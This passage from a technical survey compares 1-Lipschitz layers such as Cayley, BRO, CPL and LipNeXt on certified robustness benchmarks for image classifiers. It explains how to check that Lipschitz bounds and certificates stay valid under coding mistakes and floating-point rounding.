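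Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021) introduced CPL in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*. Its Jacobian is I − (2/‖V‖²)VᵀSV, where S is a diagonal matrix of activation slopes between 0 and 1. The eigenvalues of VᵀSV lie between 0 and ‖V‖², so those of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1. Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023) introduced SLL in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*. SLL replaces the spectral norm with AOL's rescaling, so there is no need to estimate the norm.

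The block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layer from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most similar to the Cayley layer. Its weight matrix reverses every direction in the space spanned by the columns of a parameter matrix V and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged. If V has c rows and n columns, the weight matrix has n eigenvalues of −1 and c − n of 1. The Cayley transform never produces an eigenvalue of −1, so it cannot produce any BRO matrix. BRO matrices also form a smaller family, with 1,024 degrees of freedom for 64 channels and n = 32, compared with 2,016 for the Cayley transform. At that size, BRO requires inverting a 32×32 matrix, while the Cayley transform requires inverting a 64×64 one.

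### A comparison with equal training time

Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024), in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, trained seven of these layers in the same convolutional network, with the same loss, optimizer and MaxMin activation. Each run was limited to 2, 10 or 24 hours on one GPU, so slow layers made fewer passes through the data. The networks ranged from about 1.5 million to 100 million parameters. For nearly every combination of layer, size and data set, they used 16 short runs to choose the learning rate and weight decay.

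For each layer, the table gives the highest certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 reached at any size in 24 hours. The clean accuracies are for the same CIFAR-10 networks. Imagenette contains larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, here at 256×256 pixels.

| Layer | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 76.9 | 66.3 | 34.9 | 21.2 | 78.4 |
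| CPL | 76.8 | 65.2 | 33.2 | 20.3 | 82.4 |
| LOT | 76.6 | 64.6 | 32.5 | 21.9 | – |
| SLL | 75.3 | 62.8 | 30.5 | 18.8 | 78.0 |
| AOL | 73.7 | 61.5 | 31.4 | 21.0 | 79.9 |
| BCOP | 74.6 | 61.5 | 31.2 | 17.2 | 80.1 |
| Cayley | 74.2 | 61.1 | 30.5 | 19.5 | 75.8 |

Cayley was last on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, and 2 to 7 points behind the best layer on every dataset. But it beat SLL and BCOP on Tiny-ImageNet and tied with SLL on CIFAR-100, so Prach and colleagues slightly overstate the gap when they write that Cayley "is consistently outperformed by the other methods".

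Large Cayley networks trained slowly. In two hours of training on CIFAR-10, the largest one made 17 passes through the data, while the largest CPL network made 194. Even after 24 hours, the largest Cayley network had a lower certified accuracy (60.1%) than one with a sixteenth as many parameters (61.1%).

However, speed does not explain the whole gap. At the smallest size, Cayley made 356 passes in two hours, SOC made 371 and LOT made 222. After 24 hours, certified accuracy at this size was 59.5% for Cayley, 61.3% for SOC and 63.4% for LOT.

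The technical appendix to *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* suggests that the main factor is how easily a layer can act as the identity. CPL, SLL and SOC can easily pass their input through almost unchanged. AOL and LOT start training near the identity, while BCOP and Cayley, as Prach and colleagues used them, do neither. This matters because MaxMin sorts pairs of activations, and an identity layer keeps those pairs in order, so the next MaxMin has no effect. After any other orthogonal layer, MaxMin may reorder pairs, which can bring the activations of different images closer together. For example, it maps both (−1, 3) and (3, −1) to (3, −1). If this happens at many layers, the final scores differ less and the margins shrink.

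A Cayley layer can also start as the identity if A is set to 0. Prach and colleagues left the effect of initialization to future work, so part of the Cayley layer's disadvantage may come from its starting weights.

After training, the layers differ less in speed. AOL and BCOP layers run as ordinary convolutions. A Cayley layer with stored matrices was about as fast as CPL and twice as fast as LOT, but it needed more memory than an ordinary convolution. SOC was slower because it applies many convolutions in every layer.

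This comparison doesn't rank sandwich layers because their gradients vanished during training. In the smallest network, the gradient's norm fell from 0.18 at the last layer to 0.0000003 at the first, an average drop of about 40% at each of the 26 layers in between. The network was deep, and its layers used ReLU, which discards part of the gradient. Wang and Manchester's good results with sandwich layers therefore don't carry over to every architecture.

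Prach and colleagues recommend CPL overall, because it achieved high certified accuracy while using little time and memory. It was sensitive to its starting weights, though, and one CIFAR-100 network failed completely because of numerical errors.

### Newer networks and current results

Since then, certified accuracy has risen mainly through changes to the whole network and its training. In 2024, Hu and colleagues extended LiResNet, a residual network whose training penalizes the Lipschitz constants of its convolutions instead of constraining them exactly. They used Cholesky orthogonalization for dense layers and added training images generated by a diffusion model to resemble the real ones. Lai and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the generated images and the architecture.

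Lai and colleagues then built BRONet, which uses BRO convolutions and a new loss, logit annealing. The loss is cross-entropy with an offset and a temperature, multiplied by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability of the correct class after the offset and β is constant. The factor approaches zero as p approaches 1, so images that already have large margins contribute less to training. On CIFAR-100, logit annealing raised the median certified radius from 0.258 with cross-entropy to 0.284.

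*LipNeXt*, published in January 2026, uses orthogonal matrices without a parameterization and shifts instead of convolutions. Each block first adds a trained number to every pixel position. It then multiplies the channels at each pixel by an orthogonal matrix R, shifts a quarter of the channels by one pixel up, down, left or right, and multiplies by Rᵀ. Finally, it applies a second orthogonal matrix and an activation. The shifts wrap around the image, so they only rearrange the values and preserve length.

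The optimizer stores the orthogonal matrices directly and multiplies each one by exp(Δ), where Δ is a small skew-symmetric matrix. Because Δ is small, two to four terms of its power series after the identity are usually enough to approximate the exponential. Errors still build up, so once per epoch the optimizer replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

*LipNeXt* justifies the shifts with a theorem that a one-channel convolution that wraps around preserves length only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. This is false for large kernels. One counterexample is the kernel (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which the Cayley transform produced earlier for a row of four pixels. The theorem holds if the kernel is no more than about half as wide as the image, which covers the small kernels in most networks.

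The table compares recent results with earlier ones. The last three columns give certified accuracy at each radius.

| Data | Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cayley (2021) | 21 million | No | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| | BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| | LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
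| | LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| | LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cayley (2021) | 21 million | No | 43.3 | 29.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| | BRONet | 68 million | No | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| | LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 53.3 | 41.3 | 30.5 | 21.8 |
| | LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| | LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
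| Tiny-ImageNet | Sandwich (2023) | 39 million | No | 33.4 | 24.7 | 18.1 | 13.4 |
| | BRONet | 75 million | No | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| | LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 42.5 | 32.0 | 21.8 | 15.2 |
| | LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| | BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |
| | LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

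LipNeXt has the highest certified accuracy at 36/255 on all four data sets. The October 2026 tutorial by Brau and colleagues cites no newer record for image classification.

Among models trained without generated images, older layers still do better at the largest radius on CIFAR-10. A large AOL network certifies 49.0% of the images at 108/255 and the largest SLL network certifies 47.1%, but both have clean accuracies below 74%. *LipNeXt* mentions only AOL as an exception.

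*LipNeXt* also reports ImageNet results at a radius of 1, about seven times 36/255. A separately trained model with 2 billion parameters reached 22.4% certified and 41.0% clean accuracy. LiResNet, with 51 million parameters, had reached 14.2% certified and 18.8% clean accuracy.

### Separating the layer from everything else

Lai and colleagues made the most useful comparison of layers in a modern network. They kept LiResNet's design, the new loss and the generated images, and replaced only the main convolutional layers. Some types of layer needed so much memory that they had to use shallower networks.

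| Main layers | Number | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 36/255 | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRO | 12 | 87.2 | 78.3 | 61.6 | 49.1 |
| SOC | 12 | 86.6 | 78.2 | 60.9 | 48.9 |
| Penalty only | 12 | 86.7 | 78.1 | 61.1 | 48.9 |
| Cayley | 6 | 86.7 | 77.7 | 61.1 | 48.7 |
| SLL | 12 | 85.6 | 76.8 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| Cholesky | 6 | 85.4 | 76.6 | 59.4 | 47.4 |
| LOT | 2 | 85.7 | 76.4 | 59.4 | 47.6 |

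Cayley did much better here than in Prach and colleagues' comparison. With half as many layers as BRO, it was only 0.6 points behind on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on CIFAR-100. It had the highest certified accuracy of all seven methods (37.8%) at radius 72/255 on CIFAR-100. The fairest comparison is with Cholesky, since both networks had six of these layers and 68 million parameters. Cayley scored higher than Cholesky at every radius on both data sets.

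Cayley layers may work better in a shallower network because MaxMin, which can bring different images closer together, is applied fewer times. The loss, the data and the rest of the architecture also differed between the two studies, so this explanation is uncertain.

Other changes had larger effects than the choice of layer. The next table gives the gain in certified accuracy at 36/255, in percentage points.

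| Change | Data | Gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours of training instead of 2, medium-sized Cayley network | CIFAR-10 | 5.2 | Prach and colleagues |
| 4 million generated images and the new loss, LiResNet | CIFAR-10 | 8.3 | Lai and colleagues |
| 2 million generated images, BRONet | ImageNet | 3.1 | Lai and colleagues |
| Logit annealing loss | ImageNet | 1.3 | Lai and colleagues |
| A different way to reduce image size | ImageNet | 0.5 | Lai and colleagues |
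| BRO layers instead of a penalty | ImageNet | 0.5 | Lai and colleagues |
| Four times as many parameters, LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | *LipNeXt* |
| 2 billion parameters instead of 1 billion, LipNeXt | ImageNet | 0.9 | *LipNeXt* |

The new loss contributed nothing to the 8.3 points, because LiResNet reached 78.1% with generated images with or without it. But more data brings diminishing returns. According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

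Larger networks and more training data can partly substitute for each other. On ImageNet, BRONet trained with generated images reached 40.7% certified accuracy, half a point below a LipNeXt network that had more than 20 times as many parameters and used no generated images. The LipNeXt network led by more in clean accuracy, 57.0% to 52.3%.

Without more data, increasing model size can reduce certified accuracy at larger radii. On CIFAR-10, going from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised LipNeXt's certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 but lowered it by 2.6 points at 108/255. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes at a radius of 1, certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.9% with 64, but increasing the depth to 128 layers gave no further gain (26.8%).

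At about the same size, LipNeXt beat BRONet at 36/255 by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10, 1.1 on CIFAR-100 and 3.0 on Tiny-ImageNet. The two networks differ in architecture, loss, activation and optimizer, so these gains do not show that updating orthogonal matrices directly is better than parameterizing them. *LipNeXt* tests several parts of its design separately, but it does not train the same network with Cayley matrices.

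### LipNeXt's case against Cayley layers

*LipNeXt* argues against using matrix inverses, Fourier transforms and the complex numbers that Fourier transforms require. Mainstream software stores a complex number as two 32-bit numbers, so layers that use them cannot take full advantage of processors designed for 16-bit arithmetic. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. On the same type of machine, a LipNeXt network with 1 billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, while BRONet, with 86 million parameters, took 10.5 minutes.

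That is strong evidence against Fourier-domain convolutions in large networks, but weaker evidence against the Cayley transform. LipNeXt's matrices are real and square, and the same ones are applied at every pixel, so a Cayley transform could produce them without any Fourier transform. The exact Cayley transform takes about as much arithmetic as one and a third matrix products, and its gradient takes about two more. *LipNeXt* reports that its own update adds up to five products. The matrix inverse in the Cayley transform is therefore a problem mainly because graphics processors run matrix products faster than factorizations.

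Truncated series and fixed-point iterations avoid the inverse, and LipKernel and AOC avoid the Fourier transform in networks that need learned convolutions. Updating the matrices directly still has one advantage over the Cayley transform, which is that training does not slow down near half-turns. Faster arithmetic would not remove that slowdown.

Low precision also complicates certification. Brau and colleagues warn that LipNeXt's bound depends on the arithmetic used throughout the pipeline, and Murray (2026) shows in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that rounding can make a certificate false. Rounding a Cayley network's finished weights to bfloat16 would cause the same problem.

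### Which layer suits which job

LipNeXt is the best starting point for the highest certified accuracy when the computing budget is large. BRO has the best results in a modern architecture when the budget is smaller and images are about 32×32 pixels, and it inverts smaller matrices than Cayley does. CPL is attractive when training time and memory are limited, and it did best on the 256×256 photographs. SOC is as accurate as BRO on small images, but it is slow at inference.

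AOL, BCOP and AOC suit networks that must run quickly after training, because each trained layer can be stored as an ordinary convolution kernel. AOL is also worth trying when large certified radii matter more than clean accuracy.

The Cayley layer is still a reasonable choice for convolutions on small images in networks of moderate depth, where Lai and colleagues found it close to the best. It is a stronger choice for dense and recurrent layers, which need only one real inverse per update. Cholesky orthogonalization takes similar work there and can produce reflections as well as rotations, but unlike the Cayley transform it fails if V is singular. The Cayley transform is also convenient for learning a rotation of existing weights because it starts at the identity.

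## Checking that the bound holds in code

The guarantees so far assume exact arithmetic, but a program computes the certificate. The code may not implement the theorem's formula correctly. Even correct code rounds its results, both when it calculates the bound and when it runs the network.

Coding mistakes can do far more damage than rounding. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found several such mistakes in a published certifier. They took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which leaves the network's function unchanged. The certifier then calculated a Lipschitz bound that was far too small, and reported 98.42% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the images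 it had certified. Another mistake caused the certifier to accept, at any radius, any input whose class scores were all equal, although such an input has a margin of zero.

### Weight matrices

For a layer that should be orthogonal, the first check is to compute QᵀQ − I (or QQᵀ − I for a wide matrix) and its Frobenius norm, e. The eigenvalues of QᵀQ are the squared singular values of Q, so they all lie between 1 − e and 1 + e, and

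‖Q‖ ≤ √(1 + e).

If e = 0.0002, the norm is at most 1.0001. This check proves an upper bound, up to its own rounding errors, which are negligible in 64-bit arithmetic. Checking only the largest entry of QᵀQ − I is not enough, because e can be much larger than any single entry. For example, if every entry of a 512×512 error matrix is 0.00001, e is about 0.005.

The check should cover the matrices that the trained network applies, as well as those at the start of training. A is often small at the start, which can hide errors that grow with A, such as the error from truncating a series.

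The Cayley layer in *Orthogonium* computes the extended Cayley transform with an explicit inverse instead of a linear solve. The library can first divide the free weights by an estimate of their spectral norm. The bound holds here even if that estimate is poor, because the Cayley transform gives orthonormal columns for any free weights.

For small layers, a singular value decomposition gives every singular value. This is the right check for layers that only need a norm of at most 1, such as AOL. The smallest singular value also shows how much a square layer can shrink a gradient.

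For a sandwich network, the matrix to test is AAᵀ + BBᵀ − I, because the weight matrices can have norms above 1 and neither check applies to them directly. If the norm of this matrix is at most e, repeating the earlier proof with this error gives a Lipschitz bound of 1 + e for the layer.

### Convolutions

You can build the full matrix of a convolution one column at a time by setting the bias to zero and feeding in images that each have a 1 in one channel of one pixel and zeros everywhere else. Each output is one column of the matrix. An 8×8 image with 16 channels gives 1,024 columns, few enough to compute all the singular values. For a 32×32 image with 64 channels, the matrix would take 17 GB just to store in 32-bit numbers.

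*Orthogonium* builds the layer's full matrix for 8×8 images and compares the results with faster methods that also work on large images. Padding mistakes are easier to find in small images because a larger share of the pixels is near an edge. One of the faster methods should then check the layer at its actual image size, since the same kernel can have a larger norm on a larger image.

A Cayley convolution that wraps around the image is simpler to check. Its singular values are those of the small matrices at each frequency, so a program can compute them all without building the full matrix.

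That result fails if the network uses zero padding instead. The kernel (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which the Cayley transform produced earlier for a row of four pixels, preserves length when it wraps around. If zeros replace the wrapped pixels, the input (1, −1, 1, 0) gives (0.5, −1, 1.5, −0.5), which is about 12% longer than the input. The zero-padded layer has a norm of about 1.145, so a certificate computed with a norm of 1 would overstate the radius by 14.5%.

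Zero padding does not cause this problem for a kernel that is orthogonal on images of every size, as BCOP kernels are. It is equivalent to placing the image inside a larger image of zeros, applying the wrapped convolution and cropping the result, and cropping cannot increase the norm.

### Activations and residual blocks

*Orthogonium* tests activations and residual blocks by computing their Jacobians, the matrices of derivatives, at random inputs and checking the singular values. It uses Jacobians because these layers are nonlinear, so no single matrix describes them. For layers with trained weights, such as SLL, it repeats the test after ten optimizer steps. Real training takes many more steps, so the layers also need testing after training.

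A Jacobian with norm above 1 disproves a Lipschitz bound of 1, but a passed test usually proves little, because the norm may exceed 1 at another input. MaxMin is an exception because it either keeps or swaps each pair, so testing both cases is enough. Jacobians at random inputs also don't reveal jumps, so the real-valued modReLU with a positive bias would pass the test despite its jump at zero.

These tests found a mistake in the Householder activation that Singla and Feizi published in 2022. This activation generalizes MaxMin by reflecting some pairs of numbers across a learned line and leaving the others unchanged. According to *Orthogonium*, a missing factor of 1/√2 made the activation √2-Lipschitz instead of 1-Lipschitz. After the correction, the singular values were within 0.00001 of 1.

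Suppose a network's certified radius is computed as if its one uncorrected activation were 1-Lipschitz, when the activation's bound is √2. If the computed radius is 0.20, the correct bound justifies only 0.20/√2 ≈ 0.14. With ten such activations in a row, the assumed bound is 32 times too small, and the justified radius falls to about 0.006. Whether any particular published accuracy is wrong depends on the code behind it.

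The usual mistake in residual blocks is to add the two branches without scaling. Besides the weighted average, *Orthogonium* provides a version that applies the block to half of the channels and copies the other half. This version has a Lipschitz bound of 1 and, unlike an average, preserves gradients whenever the inner block does.

### Searching and estimating the norm

The last check tests the whole network by searching for two inputs whose outputs are farther apart than the claimed bound allows. One such pair disproves the bound, as (1, −1, 1, 0) and the zero vector do for the zero-padded kernel. The ratio of output distance to input distance for this pair is 1.118, while the true norm is 1.145. A search gives only a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant, so finding no violation does not prove that the bound holds.

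The two inputs should not be too close together. If they are 0.000001 apart and the outputs have rounding errors of 0.0000001, the measured ratio can be wrong by 10% or more. Repeating the calculation in 64-bit arithmetic shows whether a violation comes from the weights or from rounding.

Power iteration, a common way to estimate a spectral norm, also approaches the true value from below. It repeatedly multiplies a vector by MᵀM, which turns it towards the direction that M stretches most, and measures how much M stretches the result. For a matrix with singular values 1.05 and 1, starting from an equal mix of the two singular directions, the estimate after five rounds is 1.037. Dividing a layer's weights by this estimate still leaves a norm of 1.013, and fifty such layers have a combined bound of 1.9.

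Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. Each round replaces M with MᵀM, which squares every singular value. After n rounds, the Frobenius norm of the result is at least as large as its spectral norm, so the 2ⁿ-th root of the Frobenius norm is an upper bound on ‖M‖. In the same example, five rounds give a bound of 1.0507.

The sound bound need not be much looser. On an MNIST network, Tobler and colleagues certified 95.74% of the test images at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified certifier. They also machine-checked the proof that their code was correct, assuming the network itself uses exact arithmetic.

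### Allowing for small errors in L

Once each layer has a proven upper bound, the certificate should use the product of these bounds instead of 1. For 50 layers with norms of at most 1.0001 and 1-Lipschitz activations,

L = 1.0001⁵⁰ ≈ 1.005.

A radius of 0.200 then becomes 0.199. Errors this small hardly matter, but the certificate is only valid if it includes them.

*Orthogonium* accepts singular-value errors of 0.0001 to 0.005, depending on the method, although its appendix also gives 0.0001 for all of these checks. Fifty layers with norms of 1.005 would have a bound of 1.283, which would reduce a radius of 0.200 to 0.156. Passing such a test therefore does not justify setting L to 1.

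### Common faults

| Fault | Symptom | Best check |
|---|---|---|
| Padding differs from the analysis | Some singular values are wrong, especially on small images | Full matrix of the convolution |
| Missing scale factor | All singular values are wrong by the same factor, such as 1.41 | Singular values or Jacobian |
| Unscaled residual sum | The Jacobian's norm can approach 2 | Jacobian of the whole block |
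| Lower precision at inference | The training weights pass, but the deployed weights have singular values scattered around 1 | All the checks again on the deployed weights |

### Rounding while the network runs

Even exact bounds on the stored weights do not account for rounding inside the network. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that ignoring rounding could make neural network verifiers give false guarantees. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) found in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* adversarial examples inside certified radii that rounding had made slightly too large. They recommend interval arithmetic, which stores a lower and an upper limit for each number and rounds the lower one down and the upper one up. Subtracting a small constant from every radius does not work in general, because the error depends on the model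 and the data.

Increasing L cannot account for rounding inside the network either. Murray points out that a network in floating-point arithmetic is not a Lipschitz function. Two extremely close inputs can produce outputs that differ by a whole rounding step, so the ratio of output distance to input distance has no useful upper bound.

Murray therefore subtracts the rounding error from the margin. In the notation used here, the condition becomes

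M > √2·L·‖δ‖ + E,

where E limits the combined rounding error in the margin at the original input and at any permitted perturbed input. For example, with a margin of 0.30, L = 1.005 and E = 0.01, the safe radius is 0.204, compared with 0.212 if L = 1 and there is no rounding.

To test whether this correction matters, Murray searched for false certificates in three ordinary 32-bit networks. Murray found some, but only at radii of about 0.000002 or less, and found none for real test images at the usual radii.

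Deliberately chosen weights did produce false certificates. Murray added 1,000,000 to the bias of every unit in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and cancelled the effect in the next layer. 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding removes much of the detail in the network's signal. Accuracy hardly changed, and the Lipschitz bound stayed the same because it does not depend on the biases. But 24 of the 9,549 certificates at radius 0.3 were now provably false. A similar change to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates.

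Murray's corrected certifier rejected all of these. The table shows the percentage of test images it certified in ordinary 32-bit networks. The last column uses a 64-bit run of each network to measure some of the rounding error instead of assuming the worst case.

| Data | Radius | Rounding ignored | Worst-case rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.7 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
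| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.7 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.1 | 18.9 | 33.0 |

The correction is small for the first two networks but removes more than half of the CIFAR-10 certificates, mainly because CIFAR-10 images are long vectors tested at a small radius. The rounding limit grows with the length of the input, while the required margin grows with the radius. A network with the same hidden layers, trained on handwritten characters, lost only 1.2 points.

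Murray's tests cover dense ReLU networks. The theory probably extends to zero-padded convolutions, but residual connections need extra error terms. The theory also assumes elementwise activations, which excludes MaxMin, even though MaxMin only sorts values and so adds no rounding error. A Fourier-domain Cayley layer would need an additional bound on the rounding error in its Fourier transforms.

The correction removed no certificates in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic the certifier could not certify any input. The certifier also assumes that sums are rounded to the same precision as the stored numbers, whereas many processors add 16-bit products in 32-bit precision. Until a certifier accounts for this, a network trained in 16-bit arithmetic can run in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic to get a certificate, but the guarantee then applies only to the higher-precision version.
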